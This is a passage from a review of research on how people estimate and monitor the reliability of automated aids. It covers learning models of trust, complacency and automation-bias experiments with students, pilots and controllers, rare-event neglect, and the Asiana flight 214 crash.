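A rating of trust can change for reasons unrelated to the failure rate. In 2022 Hutchinson and colleagues reported experiments in which students estimated an automated aid's reliability directly. The students classified vessels on a maritime display, received advice from the aid and then learned the right answer. After each vessel, they gave the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct, making between 120 and 160 estimates each. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without announcement, in one case from 95% to 55% and back every 40 vessels.

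The estimates moved toward the true reliability, but slowly and incompletely, and on the whole they were too low. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes underestimates of imperfect aids as common and suggests that errors weigh heavily because people expect machines to be flawless. In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, the response slider may also have contributed to the underestimates, because it returned to 50% before every estimate and people tend to stay near a number they have just been shown.

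The aid's latest answer had an especially large effect. In 2024 members of the same group tried to work out what kind of learning would produce this. They fitted seven models of learning, and a baseline with no learning at all, to the estimates of 240 participants. One of the models was the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way toward each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

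The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate (unrelated to the α of the Beta model). With a rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.81, and a success raises it to 0.91. Each result affects the estimate less as newer ones arrive.

A version with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one, and report the slow one unless the two differ too much, in which case they report the fast one. Suppose the rates are 0.02 and 0.3, both estimates start at 0.95, and the person switches when they differ by more than 0.2. After one failure, the slow estimate is 0.93 and the fast one 0.67, so the person reports 0.67. After one success, the gap shrinks to 0.17 and the person reports the slow estimate again, which is still 0.93, only 0.02 lower than before the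 failure.

A Bayesian model that gives every past result equal weight was never the best fit for more than 9% of the participants whose estimates clearly favoured one model. This casts some doubt on Guo and Yang's model, which also ignores the order of events. Guo and Yang's aids had constant reliability, which makes order less important, but the two-rate model also fit best in the condition where Hutchinson and colleagues' aid stayed at 75% throughout. People again differed a lot. The baseline with no learning best described 7% to 47% of the participants with a clear best fit, depending on the condition.

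Although they react strongly to the latest result, people update their estimates too little, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 240 participants each made 30 decisions with a simulated AI system whose answers the researchers had scripted. Participants' estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate of a Bayesian benchmark.

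The length of the series could explain part of the difference. For a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, the first result moves the estimate a third of the way toward that result, and the hundredth moves it about 1% of the way. Someone with a constant learning rate of 0.05 would update less than this Bayesian for the first 17 results and more from the 19th on. That person would seem to update too little in a short experiment and too much in a long one.

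### When the system gets better

Software often improves after people start using it, so it matters whether their trust increases too. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants judge, with advice from an aid, whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was 51 to 49. For 53 participants, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, in steps of ten percentage points. For another 45, it fell from 100% to 50%.

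People whose aid was getting worse lost trust in it after some delay. People whose aid was getting better also lost trust, and did not regain it even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes. Their accuracy on the task still rose, so they were apparently accepting more correct answers from an aid that they said they trusted less.

One explanation is that people who start with an aid no better than chance stop paying attention to it. In the study, run by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, so anyone who had stopped assessing the aid would not have known it was improving.

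In a second experiment, a new group of 49 people began with an aid that was 70% reliable and became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that if a system will improve over time, designers should wait until it is about 70% reliable before releasing it. The evidence for that number is weak. In the first block, the people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the other group trusted its 50% aid, which suggests that neither group could tell very well how reliable its aid was.

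Feedback helped only a little with that problem. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design with 80 people who saw the right answer after every trial. As before, accuracy followed the aid's reliability but trust did not, and this time trust stayed flat in both groups. The people who began with a perfect aid trusted it more than the others throughout, even after it had become no better than chance.

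These results seem to conflict with the vessel experiments, in which estimates slowly followed changes in reliability, but the studies asked different questions. Hutchinson and colleagues asked people after every use for a forecast about the next answer, while the Dalhousie studies asked them every ten trials how much they agreed that they could trust the system. A person may well notice that an aid has been right lately and still be unwilling to call it trustworthy. If so, a survey of operators' trust could miss a change that a question about expected errors would reveal.

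First impressions can also spread from one task to another. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a simulated AI system corrected grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different accuracy on each task. When participants ended one task with an estimate ten points higher, they started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over is sensible when nothing else is known, because a system that is good at one task is often good at others. Biswas and colleagues' view that a rational user would start afresh therefore seems too strict. Carry-over becomes a problem when skill at an easy task is a poor guide to skill at a hard one.

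People seem to find it harder to tell a system's strengths from its weaknesses, which Lee and See call functional specificity, as the system gets better. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), people watched a model that was worse at identifying one letter than another. They trusted it less on that letter when it was 60% reliable, but trusted it equally on both when it was 90% reliable, probably because a better model makes fewer errors to learn from.

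### Stretching the models to rare failures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that fail far more often than would be acceptable in a cockpit or control room, because researchers add failures in order to study them. The pharmacists' image-recognition system is normally 98.5% accurate, which would have meant one or two errors in 100 prescriptions, so Kim and colleagues picked images that lowered its accuracy to 79%.

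The models make different predictions about trust when failures are rare. Suppose a system works 1,000 times in a row and then fails once. Lee and Moray's model predicts the same sharp drop in trust as after a failure on trial 26. The Beta model, with the starting values and weights of the earlier example, predicts a drop from 0.998 to 0.994, too small for anyone to notice on a rating scale. The two-rate model predicts a large drop, but trust recovers after a few successes. None of the experiments ran long enough to show which prediction is right.

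If the delta rule holds over long periods, it would explain much of why estimates drift from the true failure rate. Take a person with a single, slow learning rate of 0.02 and a system that fails once in 1,000 uses. Right after a failure, the person's estimate of the failure rate jumps to about 2%, which is 20 times too high. It then shrinks by 2% of its current value with every success and drops below the true rate after about 150 uses. Averaged over many years, the estimate matches the true rate, but because failures are usually much more than 150 uses apart, it is too low about 86% of the time. A faster learner would forget even sooner. People in other experiments on choice also act as if rare events were less likely than they are, and operators' checking may follow the same pattern.

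Experienced operators may learn differently. In one of the other models in the 2024 comparison, people keep an estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then revise it in one step. This model has done best in studies with thousands of observations per person, which is closer to what an operator sees over a career than 160 vessels. An operator who learns this way would keep the same estimate through years of good service and might not change it after a single failure.

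All the models also assume that the person sees each failure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) addresses this by varying how long people use a decision aid and how conspicuous its errors are. It examines separately whether people's estimates rise and fall with the aid's reliability and whether the estimates match it. Estimates can follow reliability without matching it, as a calculation with the Beta model shows. Someone who gives each failure four times the weight of a success, and sees every failure, will settle on a failure rate about four times the true rate. If the same person notices only one failure in ten, the estimate will settle at about 40% of the true rate. It will still rise when the system gets worse and fall when it gets better, so the person can't tell from experience that it is too low.

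## What happens to checking when a system goes a long time without failing?

An operator's estimate of a system's failure rate matters mainly because it affects how closely the operator checks the system. In the late 1980s psychologists began to measure this checking by giving people an automated system to supervise, letting it miss a problem, and recording whether anyone noticed. People usually noticed when they had nothing else to do, but often didn't when they had other work.

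### An early experiment that found little harm

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to find conflicts, meaning any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. For half of the students, a computer announced the conflicts, but it missed two of the 24, one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the students with the aid to search less, and so to miss these two conflicts more often than the students without it.

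Each group of 20 students had 40 chances to catch a conflict. The aided group caught 35 and the unaided group caught 36. Every student caught the early conflict, but the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for the unaided students. All the misses came in the last half hour. Near the end, the averages were 26.0 seconds for the aided students and 23.9 for the unaided, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

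This is weak evidence that aids are harmless. With 20 students per group, the detection rates near the end (75% with the aid and 80% without) are compatible with anything from a 30-point loss to a 20-point gain. The students also knew that the aid would miss some conflicts and that catching these was an important part of their job, and Thackray and Touchstone thought this might have kept them motivated. They had to keep scanning the screen anyway, because they were also looking for aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs, and the computer never announced those.

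### Three tasks at once

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, participants in a simple flight simulation kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice when the routine missed a malfunction and step in. Each participant completed four half-hour sessions.

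For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught only 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was to monitor the engine caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

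The second experiment makes it unlikely that the failures were hard to see. It also helps explain the earlier null result, since Thackray and Touchstone's students had only one screen to watch and no other task to distract them.

The reason constant reliability harmed checking so much is less clear. Seeing few failures can't fully explain it, because some people in the constant condition had automation that missed almost half of all malfunctions, more than the variable automation missed on average. Changing the reliability every ten minutes may have kept people from settling into a fixed routine for dividing their attention.

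A rough calculation suggests that people and automation together can miss more malfunctions when the automation is more reliable. The variable automation missed 28% of malfunctions on average, and people missed 18% of those, so about 5% got past both. The more reliable constant automation missed only 12.5%. If its users caught a third of those, as the constant groups did overall, about 8% would have got past both.

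That reversal can't continue as reliability rises. If automation misses one malfunction in 1,000, only 0.1% of malfunctions go undetected even when the operator never checks. People may therefore check very reliable systems badly and still be safer with them than without them. Poor checking matters most when a system fails often enough to need a backup, or when its rare failures cause serious harm.

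### One failure in a long session

Experiments in which automation fails several times an hour are a poor model of a cockpit or control room. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in which the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who had several tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

The timing effect may have occurred because a longer period without failures made people less watchful, or because they were tired. Tiredness alone can have a large effect. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students who had no automated aid, and so could not have become complacent about one, took an average of 19.8 seconds to find two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. To separate the two causes, a study needs a comparison group that does the same work by hand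 for the same length of time.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended this work to more reliable systems and more practiced participants. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays, and were tested on whether they could detect a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose, as participants gained experience with the system and as the displays became more mentally demanding to check. The decline with experience is worrying for workplaces, where people use the same system for years. Tiredness is also a less convincing explanation when people can rest between sessions.

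People may fail to step in even when the failure is physically threatening. In a driving simulator, 20 people rode in automated cars travelling in a closely spaced column. In one condition the automation failed to control the car's speed, and only half the drivers took over, although otherwise they would end up ten centimetres behind the car in front. Participants rated this condition the riskiest, so at least some of them apparently recognised the danger, if only afterwards. Some may have noticed the problem but expected the system to correct it, or thought that braking by hand in a tight column would be more dangerous. Counting how many drivers took over can't distinguish these reactions from inattention.

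### Looking without seeing

The best-supported explanation for these results is Parasuraman and Manzey's, that busy people take attention away from the automated task. Neglecting a joystick task causes errors within a second or two, whereas an automated gauge usually needs no intervention. A person with nothing else to do can watch the gauge without neglecting another task, which would explain why detection was nearly perfect when monitoring was the only task.

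Putting the automated display where people already look did not solve the problem when Duley and colleagues tried it in 1997. They placed the engine gauges on top of the tracking display so that participants had the gauges in view while steering, but participants still missed failures of the automation. People can evidently look at a display without registering what it shows, as the Royal Majesty's officers may have done with the warning letters on their GPS receiver.

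This finding complicates the definition of complacency as checking too seldom, because someone can look at a gauge 20 times and take in nothing. An eye tracker would record 20 checks, but none of them would expose a failure. The finding also suggests that a rule requiring people to look at a display may achieve little unless they have to use the information, such as by writing down a value or comparing it with another source.

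Wickens noted that the measured link between rated trust and behaviour is often weak, although trust seems an obvious reason for the shift in attention. Bailey (2004) found in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, the dissertation behind the later paper, that operators who reported more trust monitored less well overall. In both of its studies, trust rose and monitoring fell as the system became more reliable. However, greater reliability could have caused both changes separately, by giving people better experiences to base their ratings on and fewer reasons to look. Poor monitoring could also raise trust, because people who monitor badly see fewer failures and so have less reason to distrust the system.

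Self-reports of effort are also a poor guide to who is checking. Thackray and Touchstone's two groups rated their attentiveness and effort similarly, although one had taken twice as long to find the first conflict the automation missed. A manager will learn more about who has stopped checking by staging a test failure than by running a survey.

### Is the first failure the worst?

Some researchers have proposed a first-failure effect, in which people handle a system's first failure worse than later ones. Until the first failure, they know only from training that the system can fail. Once they have seen it fail, they should check it more carefully. Some experiments have found the effect and others have not.

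Thackray and Touchstone's data show why a first-failure effect is hard to pin down. Students with the aid took 14 seconds longer than unaided students to detect the first conflict it missed, but only two seconds longer on the second. That drop resembles a strong first-failure effect, but it came mainly from the unaided students slowing by almost ten seconds, while the aided students improved only from 28.2 to 26.0 seconds. The first failure may have made the aided students more careful and so offset their growing tiredness, or both groups may have ended up about equally slow for reasons unrelated to it. Detection rates show the opposite pattern, since everyone caught the first failure and a quarter of the aided students missed the second.

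The experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also counts against a simple version of the effect. Their participants met failures throughout, so nearly all the failures they missed came after the first. If a first failure does make people more watchful, the change evidently doesn't last when they are busy.

A good test of whether people handle a second failure better than the first needs many participants, because each person has only one first failure. The second failure must be as hard to spot as the first, and a comparison group must meet the same problem at the same time without having seen a failure before. Experiments with a single failure, such as Molloy and Parasuraman's, can show that people handle a first failure badly but not that they would handle a second one better.

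For very reliable systems, the comparison hardly matters in practice. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses and an operator uses it 1,000 times a year for 30 years. The operator has a 74% chance of never meeting a failure, a 22% chance of meeting exactly one, and about a 4% chance of meeting two or more. Most operators who meet a failure will therefore meet only one, and will have no chance to do better on a second.

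### Expecting failures but acting as if they won't happen

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people classified vessels with an aid. When asked to forecast the aid's next answer, those participants expected more errors than it made. People who expect too many failures ought to check too often, but people supervising automation often behave as if it will not fail at all.

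Workload could explain much of this, since a busy person may skip checks they believe would be useful. Another possible explanation comes from research on choices between gambles, where the same contradiction appears even though nobody is busy.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that a rare event affects people's choices differently depending on how they learned about it. The study gave 100 students a set of choices between two options. Half read a description of the odds. The others pressed two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one for real money. One problem resembles the decision whether to check a system. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like the effort of a check, or a 10% chance of losing 32 points, like the damage from an uncaught failure. The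 gamble is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Many of the second group had barely seen the large loss. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven per button. Across all the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implies. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare events even when the sampling is fair. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a process with a 10% chance of the rare event, they will see it twice on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see it less than twice and 323 will see it more than twice.

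But longer experience doesn't remove the tendency. In an earlier study (2003), Barron and Erev had people choose between the same two options 400 times and learn the result of each choice. People still took the gamble 60% of the time, despite many chances to encounter the large loss. Researchers explain this by supposing that even people with long experience draw on only a few past cases when they decide.

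If a system fails in 1% of uses, the chance that 20 remembered uses include no failure is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. About four times in five, then, the person decides as if the system never failed. The rest of the time, the sample contains at least one failure in 20, which suggests a failure rate of 5% or more, at least five times the true rate. Over many decisions, these estimates average out to the true rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 98% of samples contain no failure.

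Erev argues in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that these samples consist of the past situations most similar to the present one, rather than the latest ones. A rare bad outcome affects people's choices most 11 to 16 rounds after it happens and least about three rounds after, a pattern that fading memory can't explain. If operators remember this way, one who has used a system 10,000 times might base a decision on only the few uses that took place on a similar night in similar weather.

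Telling people the odds does not fully prevent the problem. In an experiment Erev describes, participants knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they split almost evenly, but after seeing the results of five rounds, they took the gamble 65% of the time. If an employer tells operators a system's failure rate, the effect could wear off in the same way.

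### Both tendencies in the same person

This evidence doesn't show that the same people both ignore rare events and overestimate how likely they are. Barron and Yechiam (2009) tested this in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. In their study, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each choice, they saw the results of both options. In the second half, they also estimated the chance of the 20-point loss in the next round.

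The average estimate was 27%, well above the true rate. If the probability were 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so the students should have preferred the certain loss of 3. But they gambled 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the rare loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was. However, students who gave higher estimates tended to gamble less.

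Right after a large loss, the students thought another was less likely but became more cautious. They put the chance at 18%, compared with 28% after a round without a large loss, but took the gamble 56% of the time, compared with 77% over the whole experiment. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern among people living with suicide bombings. After an attack, these people believed the risk had gone down but behaved more carefully.

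Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the experiment three times, with 40, 132 and 240 participants. They found the same averages but argue that most people's choices do follow from their beliefs. On their account, people wrongly think they can predict when the loss will come. Someone might feel sure that a loss is coming in one round out of five, and sure that it isn't in the other four. This person's estimates average 20%, which is too high, yet they take the gamble in the four rounds that feel safe, or 80% of the time. Each choice follows from what the person believes at that moment, but they are mistaken in seeing a pattern in random events.

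The belief may also respond to incentives. Participants whose pay depended only on the accuracy of their estimates, and who made no choices, came closer to the true probability. Szollosi and colleagues also found that individuals responded in several ways, so the group averages describe some participants poorly.

The participants were choosing between buttons, not supervising equipment, so applying these results to operators is an inference. The two explanations would also call for different remedies. Reminding operators of past failures might help if they rely on small samples, but if they think they can tell when a failure is coming, they need evidence that they can't. The Royal Majesty's officers, who expected any GPS failure to be obvious, fit the second explanation fairly well.

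Several differences make it hard to predict how strong the effect would be at work. In the gambling experiments, "rare" meant 20% or less, and under the small-sample account people should neglect much rarer failures even more. Barron and Yechiam's students saw the outcome of the option they had turned down, while an operator who skips a check may never learn that the output was wrong, which should also make neglect worse. But operators have training and written procedures, and can lose their jobs over a missed failure.

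People may also think about software differently from random payoffs. After an aid made an error, participants in the vessel experiments expected less of its next answer, while Barron and Yechiam's students thought that one loss made another less likely. Barron and Yechiam cite earlier research finding that people tend to expect streaks from human performance and reversals from devices such as roulette wheels. This could explain the difference if people judge a decision aid more like a person. A direct test would record both the estimates and the checks of the same operators while they use a system that seldom fails.

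### Is complacency an explanation or a label?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued for two decades that the word "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They object that the term replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also say that no evidence could prove it false, and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They propose studying what people do and guessing less about their states of mind.

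Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They wrote that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the charge that the concepts can't be falsified. Their defence of these concepts is reasonable, but they did not set out to defend complacency.

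Dekker returned to the subject in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), after Parasuraman and Manzey had explained complacency as a matter of attention. He repeated the psychologist John Flach's complaint that such explanations are circular. Investigators say an operator lost awareness because of complacency, and their evidence of complacency is that the operator lost awareness. Dekker is especially concerned about the use of these terms outside research. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors said an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people.

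Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity mostly doesn't apply to the experiments themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people who did the same tasks with different automation, and the difference between 33% and 82% is a difference in performance, whether or not it is called complacency. The prediction that automation makes people miss more can also fail, as it did when Thackray and Touchstone tested it. The charge applies better to how researchers explain the results. They count it as complacency if people look at a gauge less often, but they may also count it as complacency if people look just as often and still miss the failure, so the concept doesn't predict much about where people will look.

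Researchers can define complacency more precisely by working out how often people should have looked, as Moray and Inagaki demanded. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled the best monitoring strategy for a multi-task flight simulation and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. They may have started with a poor strategy and gradually found a better one.

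Accident investigators rarely have a comparison group or a model of this kind. They also know the outcome, which makes the missed signs look more obvious than they were. A fairer standard would be how often other competent operators check the same equipment during uneventful work.

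## How often do pilots and air traffic controllers miss or follow automation's errors?

Simulator studies since the early 1990s suggest that professional pilots and air traffic controllers often don't catch more of automation's errors than the students in many monitoring experiments, although they have more training and more to lose from a missed failure. In several of these studies, experienced professionals followed false warnings or missed problems that the automation had not reported, even though they had better information in front of them.

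### The wrong engine and the false fire

In an early simulator study, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots an engine problem and either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. With the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with the paper one. These percentages could come from as few as four crews per group, in which case the difference would be only two crews and could easily be due to chance.

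Layton, Smith and McCoy found in 1994 that pilots planning a route around bad weather considered fewer alternatives when a computer proposed a plan at the start, and that some accepted a poor plan.

The best-known result comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998). Airline pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which electronic screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Where the automation failed without warning them, they made omission errors 55% of the time. At one point the alerting system also announced an engine fire that did not exist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, none of which confirmed this one. Every pilot shut down the engine. (Aviation Today writes "virtually all".)

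A unanimous result is informative even in a small sample. If all 20 pilots in a sample obey, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least about 86% of such pilots would.

The pilots' response is easier to defend than it looks. The displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, which can fly safely on three of its four engines, whereas a fire left burning can destroy an aircraft. A pilot who thinks a fire warning is probably true may be right to act first and investigate later. But the pilots' response contradicted their own answers on a questionnaire after the flight, where they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

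Many of them didn't know that they had broken it. When asked about the fire, 67% remembered seeing at least one supporting sign that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, interprets these "phantom memories" as a tendency to see what one expects to see. The pilots may instead have perceived the displays correctly, or never looked at them, and filled in the missing signs later to make sense of what they had done. Interviews after the flight can't distinguish these explanations, and under either one, a pilot's memory is poor evidence of what the pilot checked.

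Pilots respond to conflicting information when they notice it and have time. When indicators disagreed in a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate. Shutting down a burning engine is one of the most urgent decisions a pilot makes, so pilots may have checked less than usual when they faced the false engine fire.

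No group in the 1998 study flew without the automation, so the study can't show how many of the missed events the pilots would have caught without it.

### Students with and without an aid

The same researchers made that comparison a year later in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, with 80 students instead of pilots. Later papers often merge the two studies, which makes the students' error rates look like those of professionals. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

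Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without one. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

These figures leave out what the aid did for the students when it worked. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment, gives enough averages to reconstruct the full balance:

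| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gave about six fewer correct responses because of the aid's failures but eleven more because of its successes, so they did better overall with it. But according to the published paper's abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the aid did more harm than good.

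In the same data, each correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52 points. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. This break-even reliability of roughly 80% is within the wide range around Wickens and Dixon's estimate of 70%. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in a real cockpit one missed fire may matter more than eleven late radio calls.

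The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although the correlations were modest. As in the gambling experiments, people overestimated how often failures occurred but still acted as if the next one would not happen.

Divided attention doesn't fully explain the result either. If the students had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't measurably. Skitka found that the students who made the most errors were those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges, though they were asked after the session, so some may have been explaining their own lapses. Psychologists have long known that people put in less effort when they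 share a task with others, and Skitka and colleagues suggested that people may treat a computer as another member of the group.

People can slacken when they work with a human colleague, as they can with a computer. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one as the pilot and the other as a co-pilot who helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. On average they made 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors out of six chances for each, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. If two people each missed 41% of failures independently, both would miss only 17%. Errors in pairs evidently aren't independent, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together on the same hard inputs.

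In both experiments, people handled wrong instructions worse than missing ones. It is less clear how the two kinds of failure affect trust. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone that must avoid collisions to examine how an aid's tendency toward one kind of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it.

### When wrong advice is worse than none

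In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied a decision with higher stakes than Skitka's students faced, since the wrong response can bring down an aircraft. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two kinds of stall call for nearly opposite actions. A pilot should lower the nose in a wing stall, but doing that in a tail stall makes it worse.

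In one study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Without an aid, pilots stalled in 30% of the approaches. Correct advice lowered the stall rate to 18%, and wrong advice raised it to 89%.

Correct advice from the aid prevented 12 stalls per 100 encounters, and wrong advice added 59. The aid therefore reduces stalls overall only if it is right more than about 83% of the time (59/(12 + 59)). At 95% reliability, pilots with the aid would stall in about 22% of encounters, well below the 30% without it.

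The break-even point depends on pilots following a worse aid just as readily. They might learn to ignore it, which would limit the damage, but few pilots would encounter ice often enough to learn this. The average also combines results that differed by display and type of ice. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a command and the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. This is a problem for designers because pilots most need help in unfamiliar conditions.

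Each group had nine pilots, so the percentages are imprecise. Chance could produce the gap between 30% and 18% much more easily than the gap between 30% and 89%, so the evidence that wrong advice does harm is stronger here than the evidence that correct advice helps.

### Controllers who looked at the radar less

Air traffic controllers face the problem when automation fails to alert them. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), experienced, fully qualified controllers managed simulated traffic with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The study simulated a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes, making traffic less predictable for controllers.

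When an aid that reports conflicts between aircraft worked, air traffic controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed to report a conflict, they were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked without an aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar display less often.

Thackray and Touchstone found little harm of this kind, probably because their students had only one screen to watch. Controllers also have to communicate with aircraft and hand them over to other sectors, and their experience evidently didn't protect them from this harm.

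The eye-tracking also helps narrow down the cause. Duley's participants missed failures on gauges directly in view, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers looked less often and so had fewer chances to notice. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, that counts as complacency only if the controllers looked less often than they should have, which the study doesn't show.

### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear enough for the pilots to land by eye, and no mechanical fault explained the crash.

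According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot who was flying selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

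At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but was slowing quickly. The engines were still at idle, and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed. The airline's procedures required the pilots to abandon the landing at that point. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. According to the NTSB's presentation of the case, the instructor, who was monitoring the approach, called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots.

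The NTSB investigator Roger Cox points out in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the autothrottle worked as its designers intended. All three pilots told investigators soon afterwards that they had believed it would engage automatically and maintain the approach speed. Relying on that belief would have worked on most flights, but it was wrong in HOLD mode, and Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had not explained this clearly. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, said the pilot had counted on the aircraft for help it was not designed to give.

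In Lee and See's terms, the trust of flight 214's pilots lacked functional specificity, because they trusted the autothrottle just as much in a mode where it did nothing for them. An engineer calculating the autothrottle's failure rate would count its performance on that flight as a success, even though it silently failed to do what the pilots expected. Operators need to know how often a system won't do what they expect, which depends on their understanding of it as well as on the equipment.

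Mosier cites a similar mistake in the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode their setting of "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

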